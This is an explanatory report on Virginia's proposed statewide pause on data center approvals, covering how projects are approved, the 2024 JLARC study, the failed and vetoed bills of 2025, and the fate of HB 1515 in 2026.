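# Virginia's proposed data center moratorium: the bills and protests before the 2027 legislative session

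## How Virginia approves data centers and how a bill becomes law there

In October 2026, members of Virginia's General Assembly, the state legislature, filed bills to pause approvals of new data centers, and residents marched around the state to demand a pause. One of the bills, Senate Bill 843 (SB 843) from Senator Russet Perry of Loudoun County, would pause approvals from July 2027 until July 2030, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). *March for a Moratorium* (2026), a call to join the marches from the environmental group Appalachian Voices, lists eight stops between October 10 and October 24, including Virginia Beach and Roanoke. Hundreds of people came to the last stop, in Richmond, according to Nwoko's *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers* (2026). A moratorium is a legal stop, for a fixed time, on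 granting approvals for a kind of project, so its effect in Virginia would depend on which approvals a data center needs there and who grants them.

### Data centers in Virginia

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for websites, email, bank payments, video streams and, increasingly, training and running AI models. The fullest public account of the industry in the state is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the General Assembly's research body. The buildings look like warehouses but use far more electricity. A small one needs 5 to 20 megawatts (MW), the unit of electrical power that the industry also uses to describe a data center's size. A large one needs 100 MW or more. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW, so one large building can use as much as a city of 100,000. Companies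 now put several buildings on a single campus, and some campuses use more than 1,000 MW. The largest data centers, called "hyperscale," belong to or serve a few technology companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In the older "colocation" type, many tenants rent space in one building.

AI has raised demand for electricity because AI servers often carry graphics processors alongside ordinary ones. Graphics processors use more power, and the jobs they run are often larger. AI also gives companies more choice about where to build. Data centers cluster near their customers partly because some data, such as card payments, must arrive quickly. Training a large language model does not require that speed, so a company can do it far from the established markets. This helps explain why the dispute over data centers, once limited to a few Washington suburbs, now reaches most of the state.

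Counts of Virginia's data centers differ because sources count different things. JLARC counted sites and the buildings on them. Seets and Radde (2026) used an industry directory's listings for *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis. Their "planned" category includes buildings under construction, announced projects and land that a company is only holding for later. Cleanview's *Data centers in Virginia* (2026), a commercial tracker, counts only whole buildings. Cleanview says other totals are higher because directories often list "facilities", which can be single rooms, so one building may account for ten entries.

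| Source | Date | What it counts | Operating | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLARC | 2024 | Sites, and buildings on them | About 150 sites with 340 buildings | At least 70 new sites |
| Seets and Radde | February 2026 | Directory listings | 398 | 287 |
| Cleanview | November 2026 | Buildings | 356 | 114 under construction, 387 planned |

The table is not a reliable record of growth. Comparing JLARC's 340 buildings with Cleanview's 356 would suggest that almost nothing opened in two years, which seems unlikely given the 114 buildings now under construction. Other counts are higher. *Data centers in Virginia*, a Richmond Times-Dispatch series, reports 451 in operation, and Baxtel's *Virginia Data Center Market*, another commercial directory, lists 602 facilities in Northern Virginia alone. The planned figures are the least certain, because a project can enter Cleanview's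 list with its first public filing, long before construction starts.

Power use is probably a better guide to the size of the industry. JLARC put it at about 5,050 MW in 2024, based on utilities' forecasts of peak load, and compared that to the needs of 2 million households, or about 60 percent of those in the state. The Times-Dispatch gives only 3,583 MW for a larger number of data centers, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Hampton's *US utility Dominion expects data-center demand to double by 2039* (2025) reports that data centers took 27 percent of Dominion Energy's Virginia sales, according to the chief executive of the utility, which serves most of the industry. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) found that annual sales to commercial customers grew by nearly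 30 million megawatt-hours between 2019 and 2025, more than in any state but Texas. That increase equals a constant load of about 3,400 MW. Five years ago forecasters expected the state's demand to rise about 1 percent a year; by March 2026 they expected 5 to 6 percent, according to Virginia Business' *More data centers equal more electricity demand* (2026).

Most of this is in Northern Virginia. In 2024 three counties there, Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax, had 80 percent of the state's industry, and Loudoun alone had about half. The region had an early internet exchange point, good fiber, cheap power and the federal government as a customer, and since 2010 the state has let data centers buy their equipment free of sales tax. The Richmond area comes next. Its QTS campus in Henrico County is the largest operating in Virginia, at 921 MW, and Cleanview expects it to reach 2,054 MW when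 complete. The industry is also moving down Interstate 95 between the two regions and into the counties beside it. DC Byte, a market data firm, describes a possible 1,000 MW campus in Stafford and land that Amazon holds in Spotsylvania and Louisa. In Southside, the counties toward the North Carolina border, Microsoft has the main presence, at Boydton in Mecklenburg County, where two campuses together run at about 800 MW.

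The Roanoke Valley in the west and Hampton Roads on the coast have few data centers so far. Virginia Places' *Data Centers in Virginia* lists three in Virginia Beach and none in Roanoke as of 2019. People in these regions are arguing mostly about data centers that might be built. Google bought land for a campus in Botetourt County, just north of Roanoke, in 2025. In August 2026, the cities of Chesapeake and Virginia Beach both took up their land-use rules, as Cox and Doucette reported in *Chesapeake moves to restrict data center development, Virginia Beach presses pause* (2026).

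### The approvals one project needs

To build data centers on land it owns in Virginia, a company needs permission from the locality (Virginia's word for a county, city or town), an air permit from the state and a contract with an electric utility. The utility may also need state approval to build a power line. Developers usually pursue several of these at once.

Approval starts with the locality's zoning ordinance, which divides land into districts and lists what an owner may build in each. If a district's list includes data centers, a data center there is "by-right," meaning it needs no public hearing or vote of elected officials. In November 2026, a hyperscale data center was going up in Hanover County, north of Richmond, a few hundred feet from the local humane society. The county had permitted it by-right, with no public hearing beforehand, according to *In Hanover County, environmental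 groups rally for statewide data center moratorium* (Heckt, 2026).

Elected officials decide what can be built by right when they vote, after a hearing, on the text of the ordinance, rather than project by project. That vote may have taken place before anyone in the county had a data center in mind. JLARC traced some of the data centers now near homes to ordinances that did not treat them as an industrial use. A board that wants to judge each project can take data centers off the by-right list, after which every new applicant needs its approval.

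A developer can apply for a rezoning, which changes what may be built on a piece of land, or for a special use permit, which leaves the zoning alone and allows one use, case by case, usually with conditions. The process is much the same for both. County staff review the application, an appointed planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and then the elected board of supervisors (in a city, the council) holds its own hearing and votes. In a rezoning, the developer can offer binding promises, called proffers, about matters such as building height, noise or the distance to the nearest house. The board may still refuse. Residents have the most influence at these hearings, because the people listening can turn the project down and will later want their votes. A 2026 change in the law also gives residents more information. *Data Center Reform*, a guide to that year's bills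 by the advocacy group Virginia Conservation Network, lists as signed a measure that requires data centers to give localities an assessment of their noise at nearby homes and schools. The same law lets localities require a study of effects on water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests.

Once the zoning is settled, the company submits a site plan, a detailed drawing of the buildings, roads, drains and landscaping. Local staff check it against the ordinance and must approve it if it complies, however unpopular the project is. There is no public hearing. This is the main local approval for a by-right project, so a moratorium that stopped only rezonings and special use permits would leave every by-right project free to proceed. *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026) reports that SB 843 would bar approval of site plans and plans of development (some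 localities' name for much the same document), as well as rezonings and special use permits.

The company next needs an air permit from the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), because nearly every data center keeps diesel generators for power failures, and diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles. The permit sets the conditions under which the generators may run, for how long, and how much they may emit in a year. Nearly all data centers in the state have "Tier 2" generators, which DEQ allows to run only in emergencies and for routine maintenance tests. Agency staff decide most applications. For large enough sources of pollution, DEQ issues a public notice, accepts written comments and sometimes holds a hearing, but smaller sources often get permits without these steps. DEQ's review covers emissions and not whether a data center belongs on the site,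 so residents can't use it to contest the location.

The utility, which is Dominion for most projects and an electric cooperative for others, is the only party in the approval process that is not a government. Its engineers work with PJM, which operates the regional grid Virginia shares with other states, to determine what lines and substations the new load requires. The utility signs a series of contracts, the last of which is an electric service agreement. Nobody holds a hearing on an individual connection, but this step may slow projects the most. Dominion announced a capacity shortage in 2022, and DC Byte estimates that larger projects wait four to seven years or more. According to JLARC, utilities appear to have the authority to delay a large customer when there isn't enough transmission capacity, but it is less clear whether they may do so when there isn't enough generation.

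Dominion said in a February 2026 filing that data centers had requested about 70,000 MW, nearly three times its system-wide peak of 24,678 MW, set on January 23, 2025 (JoJack, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*, 2026). Contracts covered less, nearly 53,800 MW by July, up 5,300 MW since December (Saha and Kearney, *Top US data center-serving utility Dominion tops profit estimates*, 2026). By the end of October they covered 54,900 MW, but only a little over 12,000 MW of that was under an electric service agreement (DiGangi, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*, 2026). The rest is at earlier stages, and some of it may never be built.

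If the new load requires a high-voltage transmission line, the utility must apply to the State Corporation Commission (SCC), which also sets electricity rates and approves power plants. Its three judges, elected by the General Assembly, consider whether the line is necessary and whether its route keeps harm to land, scenery and historic places reasonably low. Landowners and localities can take part in the case, and residents can comment and testify, but the case covers only the line. By then, the locality has often approved the data centers that need it, and the commission cannot undo a rezoning.

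So the public's chance to speak varies widely, even between projects that look alike. A project that needs a rezoning and a new transmission line will go through at least three hearings. A by-right project with modest generators, beside a transmission line that already has spare capacity, can go from land purchase to construction without neighbors ever getting a chance to address the people deciding.

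### The General Assembly's calendar

The state legislature can change any of these steps, since Virginia's localities have only the powers that the state gives them. It has a 100-member House of Delegates and a 40-member Senate, and it meets every January. Members may file bills months ahead, so some filed bills in October 2026 for the session that Heckt reports will open on January 13, 2027. Filing a bill commits only its sponsor, whom Virginia calls the patron, to supporting it.

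When the session opens, each bill goes to a committee, and often from there to a subcommittee of a few members. Most bills that fail do so at this stage. The first moratorium bill, House Bill 1515 (HB 1515) from Delegate Irene Shin of Fairfax County, did not get past committee. *Local approval of data centers; temporary moratorium* (2026), the entry for the bill on the tracking site FastDemocracy, shows that Shin introduced it on January 23, 2026, and that it went to a subcommittee of the House Rules Committee a week later. On February 2 the subcommittee recommended continuing it to 2027, and on February 6 the full committee agreed. Both were voice votes, so there is no record of how each member voted.

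A committee can continue a bill, or carry it over, from an even-year session to the following odd year instead of passing or killing it. The bill keeps its number and text, and the committee can work on it between sessions. The legislature sets a date before the new session by which the committee must act, and a bill still waiting on that date dies without a vote. Bills can't be carried over from an odd year to the next even one, so if a moratorium bill fails in 2027, its supporters would have to introduce a new one in 2028. Committees often carry bills over. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 61 data center bills in Virginia in 2026 and reported 15 going to the governor and the other 46 carrying over. The second number is probably too high, since Virginia Conservation Network lists at least one data center bill from that session as defeated, but it gives a rough idea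 of how many bills were left for 2027.

The state constitution limits odd-year sessions to 30 days, but the two chambers can extend them by a two-thirds vote and customarily do so, to 46 days. If they follow that custom in 2027, the session would end in the last days of February. "Crossover", about halfway through the session, is the deadline for each chamber to finish with its own bills and take up those the other has passed. To pass, a bill needs a majority in both chambers, with identical wording. If the versions differ, a small conference committee of delegates and senators tries to write one that both chambers will accept.

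The bill then goes to Governor Abigail Spanberger, who took office in January 2026. She can sign it, veto it, return it with amendments, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law without her signature. For the many bills that pass in the last week, she has 30 days from the end of the session to act. Lawmakers then return for a short reconvened session, which should fall in early April in 2027, to consider the bills she has sent back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, or 67 delegates and 27 senators if everyone attends. Accepting her amendments takes only a majority. If lawmakers reject the amendments, the original bill returns to her, and she can sign it or veto it, with no further session in which lawmakers could override the veto. SWVA Today reported that in her first year she signed the first of several measures she had wanted to amend, after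 the General Assembly rejected her changes.

New laws usually take effect on July 1. A bill with an emergency clause can take effect sooner, but it needs four-fifths of the votes in each chamber, which a disputed measure has little chance of getting. Even if a moratorium passed easily in February, localities, DEQ and the SCC could ordinarily keep approving projects under the existing rules until July.

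## The state's 2024 study and the bills that failed in 2025

In 2025, supporters and opponents of new data center rules both argued from the study that JLARC published on December 9, 2024. The 14 legislators on the commission had ordered it a year earlier. They asked their staff to forecast the industry's growth, assess its effects on power demand, electric rates, local revenue, natural and historic resources, and neighbors, and determine whether the state could improve its sales tax exemption for data centers.

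The staff held more than 250 interviews, including nearly 40 with data center companies and developers and nearly 20 with residents and neighborhood groups. They counted data centers from state air permits and county property records, and got water-use figures from six utilities. Two outside groups did the modeling. The Weldon Cooper Center at the University of Virginia forecast electricity demand and estimated the industry's economic impact. Energy + Environmental Economics (E3), a consulting firm, worked out what power plants and lines the demand would require and what they would cost customers.

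### How much power the growth would take

The Weldon Cooper forecast started from utilities' past sales rather than developers' requests for power, which can be speculative. It is "unconstrained," meaning it doesn't account for limits on how fast utilities can build. The forecasters also produced a case with no new data center demand and one that JLARC calls "half of unconstrained demand." Despite its name, that case halves only the growth from data centers, so its total for 2040 falls midway between the other two.

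E3 then modeled each case with and without the Virginia Clean Economy Act, a 2020 law that requires the state's two big investor-owned utilities to move to renewable power and retire their carbon-emitting plants by 2045, unless that would threaten reliability. In the table, each range gives the result without the act first, then the result with it. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours.

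| Growth in data center demand | Electricity use in 2040 | Generating capacity added in Virginia, 2025 to 2040 | Transmission capacity added into Dominion's zone | Change in yearly net imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 401 TWh | 54,100 to 56,300 MW | 3,500 MW | up 62 to 73 TWh |
| Half | 284 TWh | 31,200 to 34,700 MW | 3,100 MW | up 24 TWh |
| None | 167 TWh | about 18,500 to 22,000 MW | none | down 17 to 19 TWh |

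For comparison, Virginia had about 36,000 MW of generating capacity at the start, could bring in 8,700 MW from neighboring zones and imported 38 TWh a year. The state's electricity use would grow by about 15 percent in 15 years without new data centers, but would double in ten years with unconstrained growth.

JLARC judged that building enough power generation for unconstrained growth would be "very difficult." Virginia would need a large new gas plant of 1,500 MW every year or year and a half for 15 years, solar farms at twice the 2024 pace, and more wind power than all the offshore sites secured so far could supply. Meeting half the growth would still be "difficult." At that level, if the state set aside the Clean Economy Act, it would need a large gas plant every two years for 15 years, as fast as Dominion built them in its busiest recent period, 2012 to 2018. Both cases also rely on new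 nuclear plants of a kind that nobody has yet built in the United States.

Halving the growth cuts the new generating capacity by about 40 percent but the new transmission capacity into Dominion's zone by only about a tenth. Growth would therefore have to slow by much more than half for Virginia to avoid most of the big transmission lines.

These forecasts date from 2024, and although demand has risen since, it is not yet clear which case is closer. JLARC's unconstrained case implies growth of about 7 percent a year to 2030, and the half case about 4 percent. By March 2026, forecasters expected growth between the two, at 5 to 6 percent, according to Virginia Business. Commercial sales rose by an average of about 5 TWh a year from 2019 to 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration, while the half case needs total use to grow by 7 TWh a year and the unconstrained case by 13. Growth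 was probably faster in the later years, but either case would still need a marked acceleration. Dominion's contracts suggest one is coming, although most of that capacity has no final service agreement. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose research JLARC used to check the first five years of its forecast, still expects steep growth nationally. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the laboratory expects data centers' share of the country's electricity use to rise from roughly 4.5 percent to between 9.5 and 15 percent by the end of the decade.

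### Why household bills would rise

In 2024 data centers were paying their share of the electric system's costs. E3 independently divided Dominion's generation and transmission costs among customer types, and each type's share was within two percentage points of the utility's own figure. JLARC still expected data centers to raise other customers' bills.

This can happen under fair rates because regulators divide the power system's total cost among customers, and new data centers raise that total. Suppose a system costs $100 million a year and households use half the electricity, so they pay $50 million. New data centers then double total electricity use, and the households' share falls to a quarter. If the system's cost also doubles, to $200 million, households still pay $50 million. But if new plants cost more than old ones and the total reaches $240 million, households pay $60 million for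 the same amount of electricity as before.

JLARC expected utilities to build plants and lines that they otherwise would not need, and to recover the cost from all customers over decades. It also expected tight supply to raise the market price of energy, and heavier reliance on imports to expose the state to price spikes like those during a winter storm in 2022.

The estimate is for a Dominion household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. In the half case, growth in data centers would add $6 to $7 a month by 2030 and $14 by 2040, in 2024 dollars. In the unconstrained case, it would add $22 to $23 by 2030 and $33 to $37 by 2040. These figures leave out inflation, local distribution and most new lines within Dominion's zone, and JLARC noted that the whole bill would rise by more.

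A slowdown in Virginia alone would not prevent all of this, because developers could build in other states that share the PJM market, and prices would still rise across the region. JLARC also warned that if the industry shrank, the remaining customers would have to cover more of the cost of the existing system. A pause on new approvals would not by itself shrink the industry, so the point about other states is more relevant to a moratorium. On the other hand, if utilities build for data centers that never open or that close early, other customers could end up paying for plants and lines nobody needs.

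### Jobs, tax revenue and neighbors

JLARC credited the industry with 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in labor income and $9.1 billion in economic output a year, each a little over 1 percent of the state total. The figures are averages for fiscal years 2021 to 2023. They include jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their pay, but they do not subtract health or environmental costs. About 59,000 of the jobs came from building and equipping data centers. A building can employ 1,500 workers at the height of construction, but a typical one has about 50 once it opens, half of them contractors. Most of these jobs therefore last only as long as companies keep building, which gives construction unions and contractors a strong reason to oppose a pause.

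The sales tax exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal 2023. The state's share was $683 million, while its next largest business incentive cost $74 million. For each dollar the state gave up, it got back 48 cents in revenue, compared with 41 cents for its average incentive. Local governments do better because they tax the buildings and the computers. Data centers supplied 31 percent of Loudoun County's revenue and 7 percent of Prince William's.

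The study found that most data centers used no more water than a large office building, about 6.7 million gallons a year. But 11 buildings used more than 50 million gallons each in 2023, and one used 243 million. The whole industry used 2.1 billion gallons, over a third of it treated wastewater, and accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the water withdrawn in the state. Excluding treated wastewater, data centers used from 0.2 to 21 percent of a local utility's supply, so the statewide average is a poor guide to their effect on a county with limited groundwater.

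At least 15 data center sites, or about one in ten, had drawn noise complaints from neighbors, and 29 percent stood within 200 feet of land zoned for housing. The noise they complained about measured 40 to 59 decibels, usually within local limits of 55 or 60. Its constancy bothered residents more than its volume, and they described a hum that disturbed their sleep, gave them migraines or kept them off their decks. Local rules are poorly suited to this noise because most use a scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, and because state law caps the penalty for repeat violations of a noise ordinance at $500, a trivial sum for the companies involved.

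The industry also had permits for about 8,000 backup generators. Because operators run them mainly for tests, their emissions in 2023 came to 7 percent of what the permits allow. In Northern Virginia, they produced less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. A long regional blackout could raise that share. If every data center there reached its permit limit, the generators would emit more than 9,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about half of what all sources in the region usually emit in a year. The effect on the air next to a large cluster was unknown, and DEQ had begun a three-year study to measure it.

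### What JLARC recommended

JLARC made eight recommendations and listed ten "policy options," most of which it thought were choices for elected officials. On electricity, it said the General Assembly should clarify that utilities may delay, but not deny, service to a large customer when power plants or lines fall short. It also said large data centers should be required to join demand response programs, in which customers use less power or send some back when the grid is under strain, and Dominion should be required to plan for the risk of building too much. Other recommendations would give localities clear authority to ask for estimates of water use, require noise studies before approval and limit low-frequency noise.

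None of these recommendations would stop the industry, and one would help it expand by making clear that data center sites qualify for state site-development grants. The most restrictive option was to let the tax exemption expire in 2035, which JLARC thought would probably slow growth and might stop it. The other options were to extend the exemption to 2050, in full or in part. JLARC also saw no compelling reason for the state to take over local decisions about where data centers go, since only a minority had harmed residents and the localities responsible were changing their rules.

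### The bills of 2025

The legislature met on January 8, 2025, 30 days after the study came out. Cardinal News reported that March that lawmakers from both parties had introduced about 20 data center bills, and that four remained when the regular session closed in February. Senator Perry, who would file a bill in October 2026 for a three-year moratorium, led the news conference that introduced the package. At the time, she presented it as a way to ensure economic growth while protecting natural resources. Supporters titled their summary *Four Pillars of Responsible Data Center Growth*.

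SB 960, from Perry and Republican Senator Richard Stuart, would have had the SCC determine whether other customers were unreasonably subsidizing data centers and then write rules to "eliminate or minimize" the subsidy. Delegates Michelle Maldonado and Michael Webert sponsored the House version, HB 2101. Until the rules were ready, the bills would also have shielded households and other businesses from the cost of new infrastructure built mainly for data centers, according to *Four Pillars of Responsible Data Center Growth*. The bills went further than JLARC, which had found no unfair division of current costs and preferred to leave rate design to the utilities and the SCC.

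HB 2101 did not pass. SB 960 reached a conference committee with HB 2084, a milder bill from Delegate Shin, later the patron of the first moratorium bill. Shin's bill originally called for a separate customer class for data centers, but the final versions of the two bills were identical and no longer contained the words "data center." They required the SCC to decide, in a case filed by July 2027, whether Dominion and Appalachian Power, which serves much of western Virginia, classified their customers reasonably, and to consider whether new classes made sense. Perry objected that the SCC could already do this, and she let SB 960 die rather than put her name on it. Shin's bill passed and became law. The SCC's later rulings on who pays went well beyond what the law required.

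HB 2027, from Delegate Josh Thomas of Prince William County, came closest to letting the state refuse large new electricity users. A utility would have needed SCC approval before committing to serve any new user of more than 25 MW. The commission would have considered the project's effect on the grid and on costs, its economic value and its fit with state energy and environmental policy. JLARC had considered this kind of review and said it would depart from American utilities' usual duty to serve all customers and could be challenged in court. The bill failed. Even if it had passed, the SCC would have reviewed projects one at a time, and those that met the criteria could have gone ahead.

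HB 2035, from Delegate Shelly Simonds, would have required facilities of more than 30 MW to report their energy and water use to DEQ, which would have published the figures on a public website and charged the owners for the cost. King & Spalding's *Public Pressure Forces Virginia Legislature to Consider New Regulations* (2025), an analysis by a law firm that advises developers, describes the reports as quarterly, while the supporters' summary describes them as annual. Owners would also have had to give DEQ 60 days' notice of any substantial change in their operations. The bill also failed, so the state still lacked a public record of each large data center's energy and water use.

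Senator Danica Roem's SB 1047 began as the demand response requirement that JLARC had recommended, for users of at least 25 MW, but lawmakers reduced it to a study before sending it to the governor. McGuireWoods' *Legislation Adopted by the 2025 General Assembly* (2025), a summary from another law firm, lists among the failed proposals repealing the tax exemption, allowing data centers only on industrial land, and banning them within a quarter mile of parks, schools and land zoned for homes. The last two would have barred data centers from much of the state, but not all of it. Cardinal News reported in May that a few narrower measures became law. Two of them came from JLARC's list: credits for large customers that buy battery storage, and permission for electric cooperatives to serve the biggest users through separate companies, so that an unpaid bill would not bankrupt the cooperative.

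### Youngkin's veto

The most important bill to reach Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican in his last year in office, would have required site assessments for some new data centers. Thomas sponsored it in the House as HB 1601, and Senators Adam Ebbin and Jennifer Carroll Foy sponsored it in the Senate as SB 1449. It covered new data centers of 100 MW or more that needed a rezoning, special exception or special use permit. The developer would have had to study noise at homes and schools within 500 feet, and the utility would have had to tell the locality which substations and what transmission voltage the project required. Localities could also have asked for studies of natural and historic resources.

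The bill was modest. It would not have applied to by-right projects or to most expansions of approved sites. Thomas told Cardinal News that leaving current projects alone was necessary to get it passed. It also would not have required a locality to turn down a data center that did badly in the studies. The House still split over an early version, passing it 57 to 40, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy.

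Youngkin returned the bill in March with two proposed changes, summarized in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). One would have let localities choose whether to require the assessments, and the other would have kept the law from taking effect unless the legislature passed it again in 2026. The House rejected the changes 85 to 11, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1601* (2025). Eighty-five votes would have been enough to override a veto in the House, but Youngkin vetoed the bill on May 2, a month after the reconvened session, when lawmakers could no longer vote on it.

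In his veto statement, Youngkin called the bill "unnecessary red tape" and a "one-size-fits-all approach," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin Vetoes Bipartisan Data Center Reform Bill* (2025). He argued that local governments should decide such matters and that Virginia should not risk losing its place as "the data center capital of the world." McGuireWoods' *Virginia Governor Vetoes Data Center Bill* (2025) lists the figures he relied on, including JLARC's figures of 74,000 jobs and $24 billion in capital investment in fiscal 2023. The investment figure overstates the benefit to Virginia, because JLARC had found that about two-thirds of such spending went to equipment, mostly from suppliers outside the state, and only about a fifth to construction.

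His argument about local choice had more support in the study. JLARC had recommended allowing localities to require sound studies, not forcing them to, which is close to what he proposed in March. But the clause requiring a second vote would have delayed even that, and the veto left localities still unsure of their powers, which JLARC had wanted the legislature to clarify. Ebbin said the bill would have given local governments helpful information, and that industry representatives had told him they did not ask for the veto. Thomas accused Youngkin of favoring "rapid, unconstrained data center development" over the concerns of residents, according to WTOP's *Virginia data center reform bill vetoed by Gov. Youngkin* (2025). Ebbin said he and Thomas would bring the bill back in 2026, when Youngkin would be out of office. A similar measure became law that year.

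## The first moratorium bill and the laws passed in the 2026 session

The site assessment bill that Youngkin vetoed came back in January 2026 with better prospects. Spanberger, a Democrat, replaced him that month, and her party had enlarged its majority in the House. By early February, Cardinal News had counted at least 28 data center bills. Delegate Thomas, who had sponsored the vetoed bill, was optimistic, although he saw no clear change in which lawmakers wanted new rules. Spanberger's office was cautious, saying that local leaders know their communities best and the state could help them make informed decisions, and that data centers should plan for their own power and water without raising costs for everyone else. Her office's position on who should decide where data centers go was close to Youngkin's. Shin's HB 1515 would instead have made every locality in the state stop approving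 them.

### What HB 1515 would have stopped

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026), which is one short section, would have barred localities from giving final approval to a new data center, whether the developer had applied for a rezoning, a site plan, a plan of development, a special use permit or the very similar special exception. Because the list includes site plans, the bill would have covered by-right projects. A project like the one beside the humane society in Hanover County would have had to wait if staff had not yet approved its site plan.

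The bill would have barred only final approval. Staff could have kept reviewing applications, planning commissions could have kept holding hearings and making recommendations, and boards could still have rejected projects. A locality could therefore have had many reviewed applications ready for a vote when the pause ended.

Building permits are not on the list, so a company with an approved site plan could have kept building. The bill, which takes its definition of a data center from the state tax code, also doesn't specify whether another building on an existing campus counts as a "new" data center. That is a large gap because many projects are now campuses.

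HB 1515 would have restricted localities but not state agencies or utilities. DEQ could have kept issuing air permits, the SCC approving transmission lines, and Dominion signing contracts with developers. Senator Perry's later bill, SB 843, would also bar state approvals, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). Shin's bill also required no work during the pause, such as a study, a statewide plan or new siting rules.

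### Why the pause depended on the power queue

The pause on local approvals would have ended on July 1, 2028, or sooner if utilities had fulfilled "all pending requests for interconnection to distribution service" from data centers.

Shin tied the pause to the queue because a county board can approve a data center without knowing when the utility can supply it with power, so approved projects pile up. Virginia Conservation Network's *HB1515 Talking Points* (2026) put Dominion's contracts with data centers at 47,000 MW, with only about 10,000 MW at the final stage, an electric service agreement. The group thought most of those projects probably had their local approvals already. It argued that a pause would let Dominion connect them before more projects joined the queue, and would discourage speculators from buying land near power plants and transmission lines in the hope of getting power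 early.

The fixed date would almost certainly have come first, because DC Byte estimates that larger projects wait at least four years for a connection. The pause would have lasted two years if the bill had passed in 2026 and taken effect that July, but only one if lawmakers had passed the same text in 2027. The backlog grew, and by the end of October 2026 Dominion's contracts had risen by almost 8,000 MW.

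The condition about the queue was also circular. The bill would have barred localities from approving data center site plans until utilities had connected every data center waiting for power. Some of those waiting probably still needed a site plan approved before they could be built, so utilities could never have met the condition unless those developers withdrew their requests.

The bill also set no cutoff date for pending requests, so new ones could have kept the queue open. Because it covered requests to any electric utility, a county in Appalachian Power's territory would apparently have had to wait for Dominion to clear its backlog in Northern Virginia. In the bill as written, the 2028 date was the only reliable limit on the pause. A committee could have fixed these problems by adding a cutoff date and an exception for projects already in the queue.

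Supporters were also only partly right that the bill would put approved projects first. It would have held back competitors that still needed a local approval, but it did not set the order in which Dominion connects projects. Art Howe of SaveOrangeCountyVA, a residents' group that backed the bill, told the subcommittee in writing that Dominion decides by engineering constraints, not order of application, so some projects wait seven years while others connect within months. A newer project with an approved site plan and a convenient location could still have been connected before one that had waited longer.

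### What residents asked for

About 60 people sent written comments, which appear in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB1515*. None opposed the bill, though two wrote about unrelated matters. About a third of the comments came from Goochland County, just west of Richmond, where the board of supervisors had voted in November 2025 to create a "Technology Overlay District" to attract data centers and other technology companies. Nick Klym, who had bought a house nearby that March, wrote that a developer now wanted to add 900 acres to the district for a campus of eight data centers next to his neighborhood, and that no power lines served the land.

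Residents of the Roanoke Valley wrote about Google's planned campus in Botetourt County. One said the county's supervisors had worked on the deal for a year and a half without public input. Another worried about drinking water from the Carvins Cove reservoir. Other writers from around the state complained about rising electric bills, diesel exhaust, noise, lost farmland and falling home values.

HB 1515 would have delayed new projects that might cause these problems without changing the rules for them. It set no minimum distance from houses and no limit on noise or water use. Several writers expected the state to spend the pause on studies and regulations, but the bill required neither. Goochland's overlay district would have stayed in place, but the county could not have approved site plans for new data centers there until the pause ended. A Wythe County resident called the two-year pause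 a start but doubted it would be long enough to clear the backlog.

Organized supporters described a narrower aim. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a land conservation group, called HB 1515 "a pro-orderly development bill" and said it was not against data centers. A few residents repeated sentences from the conservation groups' talking points almost word for word. The comments show where opponents of data centers had organized by early 2026, but they are weak evidence of what Virginians as a whole thought of a pause.

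### How HB 1515 died

Shin introduced HB 1515 on the last day for filing most bills. The House Rules Committee sent it to its Studies Subcommittee, which mostly handles proposals for studies, advisory boards and task forces. The subcommittee met at 7:30 a.m. on February 2 with dozens of measures on its agenda. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Rules* (2026), the committee's record of that meeting, shows that members killed many of the measures by recorded vote. They used voice votes to recommend carrying over others, including HB 1515 and a bill to keep Virginia on daylight saving time all year, and the full committee agreed.

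That gave the committee until midnight on November 16, 2026, to act. The Virginia House of Delegates' *House Resolution No. 6* (2026), which sets the chamber's rules for both years, lets a committee take up a carried-over bill between the two regular sessions "and not otherwise." The deadline appears in the Virginia General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution No. 29* (2026), which proposed the session's schedule, and in the calendar that the Virginia General Assembly (2026) adopted for 2027.

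The last entry in the House's record of the bill, "Continued from last session," is from July 21, the day after filing opened for 2027 bills. The entry was probably clerical, not a sign that someone had revived the bill, because other bills the subcommittee carried over have the same entry on the same day. At the end of November, two weeks after the deadline, the record showed no later action by the committee.

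HB 1515 is therefore dead, and any moratorium in 2027 will have to come from another bill. In May, Virginia Conservation Network listed HB 1515 as defeated, although the committee still had six months to take it up.

### What the legislature passed instead

MultiState's totals for the session are only partly reliable, but its figure of 15 bills sent to the governor is plausible. Published summaries name at least 11 bills on data centers or their power costs that passed both chambers. Some of these are House and Senate versions of the same measure, so the 15 bills amount to fewer than 15 separate laws.

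Its figure of 46 bills carried over is too high if its total of 61 includes every bill filed, because committees merged some bills into others instead of carrying them over. HB 511 was merged into HB 153, according to VPAP (2026), a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics, and Senator Ebbin's SB 130 was merged into SB 94. The conservation network's list doesn't confirm the number either, because it labels as "defeated" both HB 1515, which was still pending at the time, and Perry's SB 339 on grid costs, which MultiState reports as carried over.

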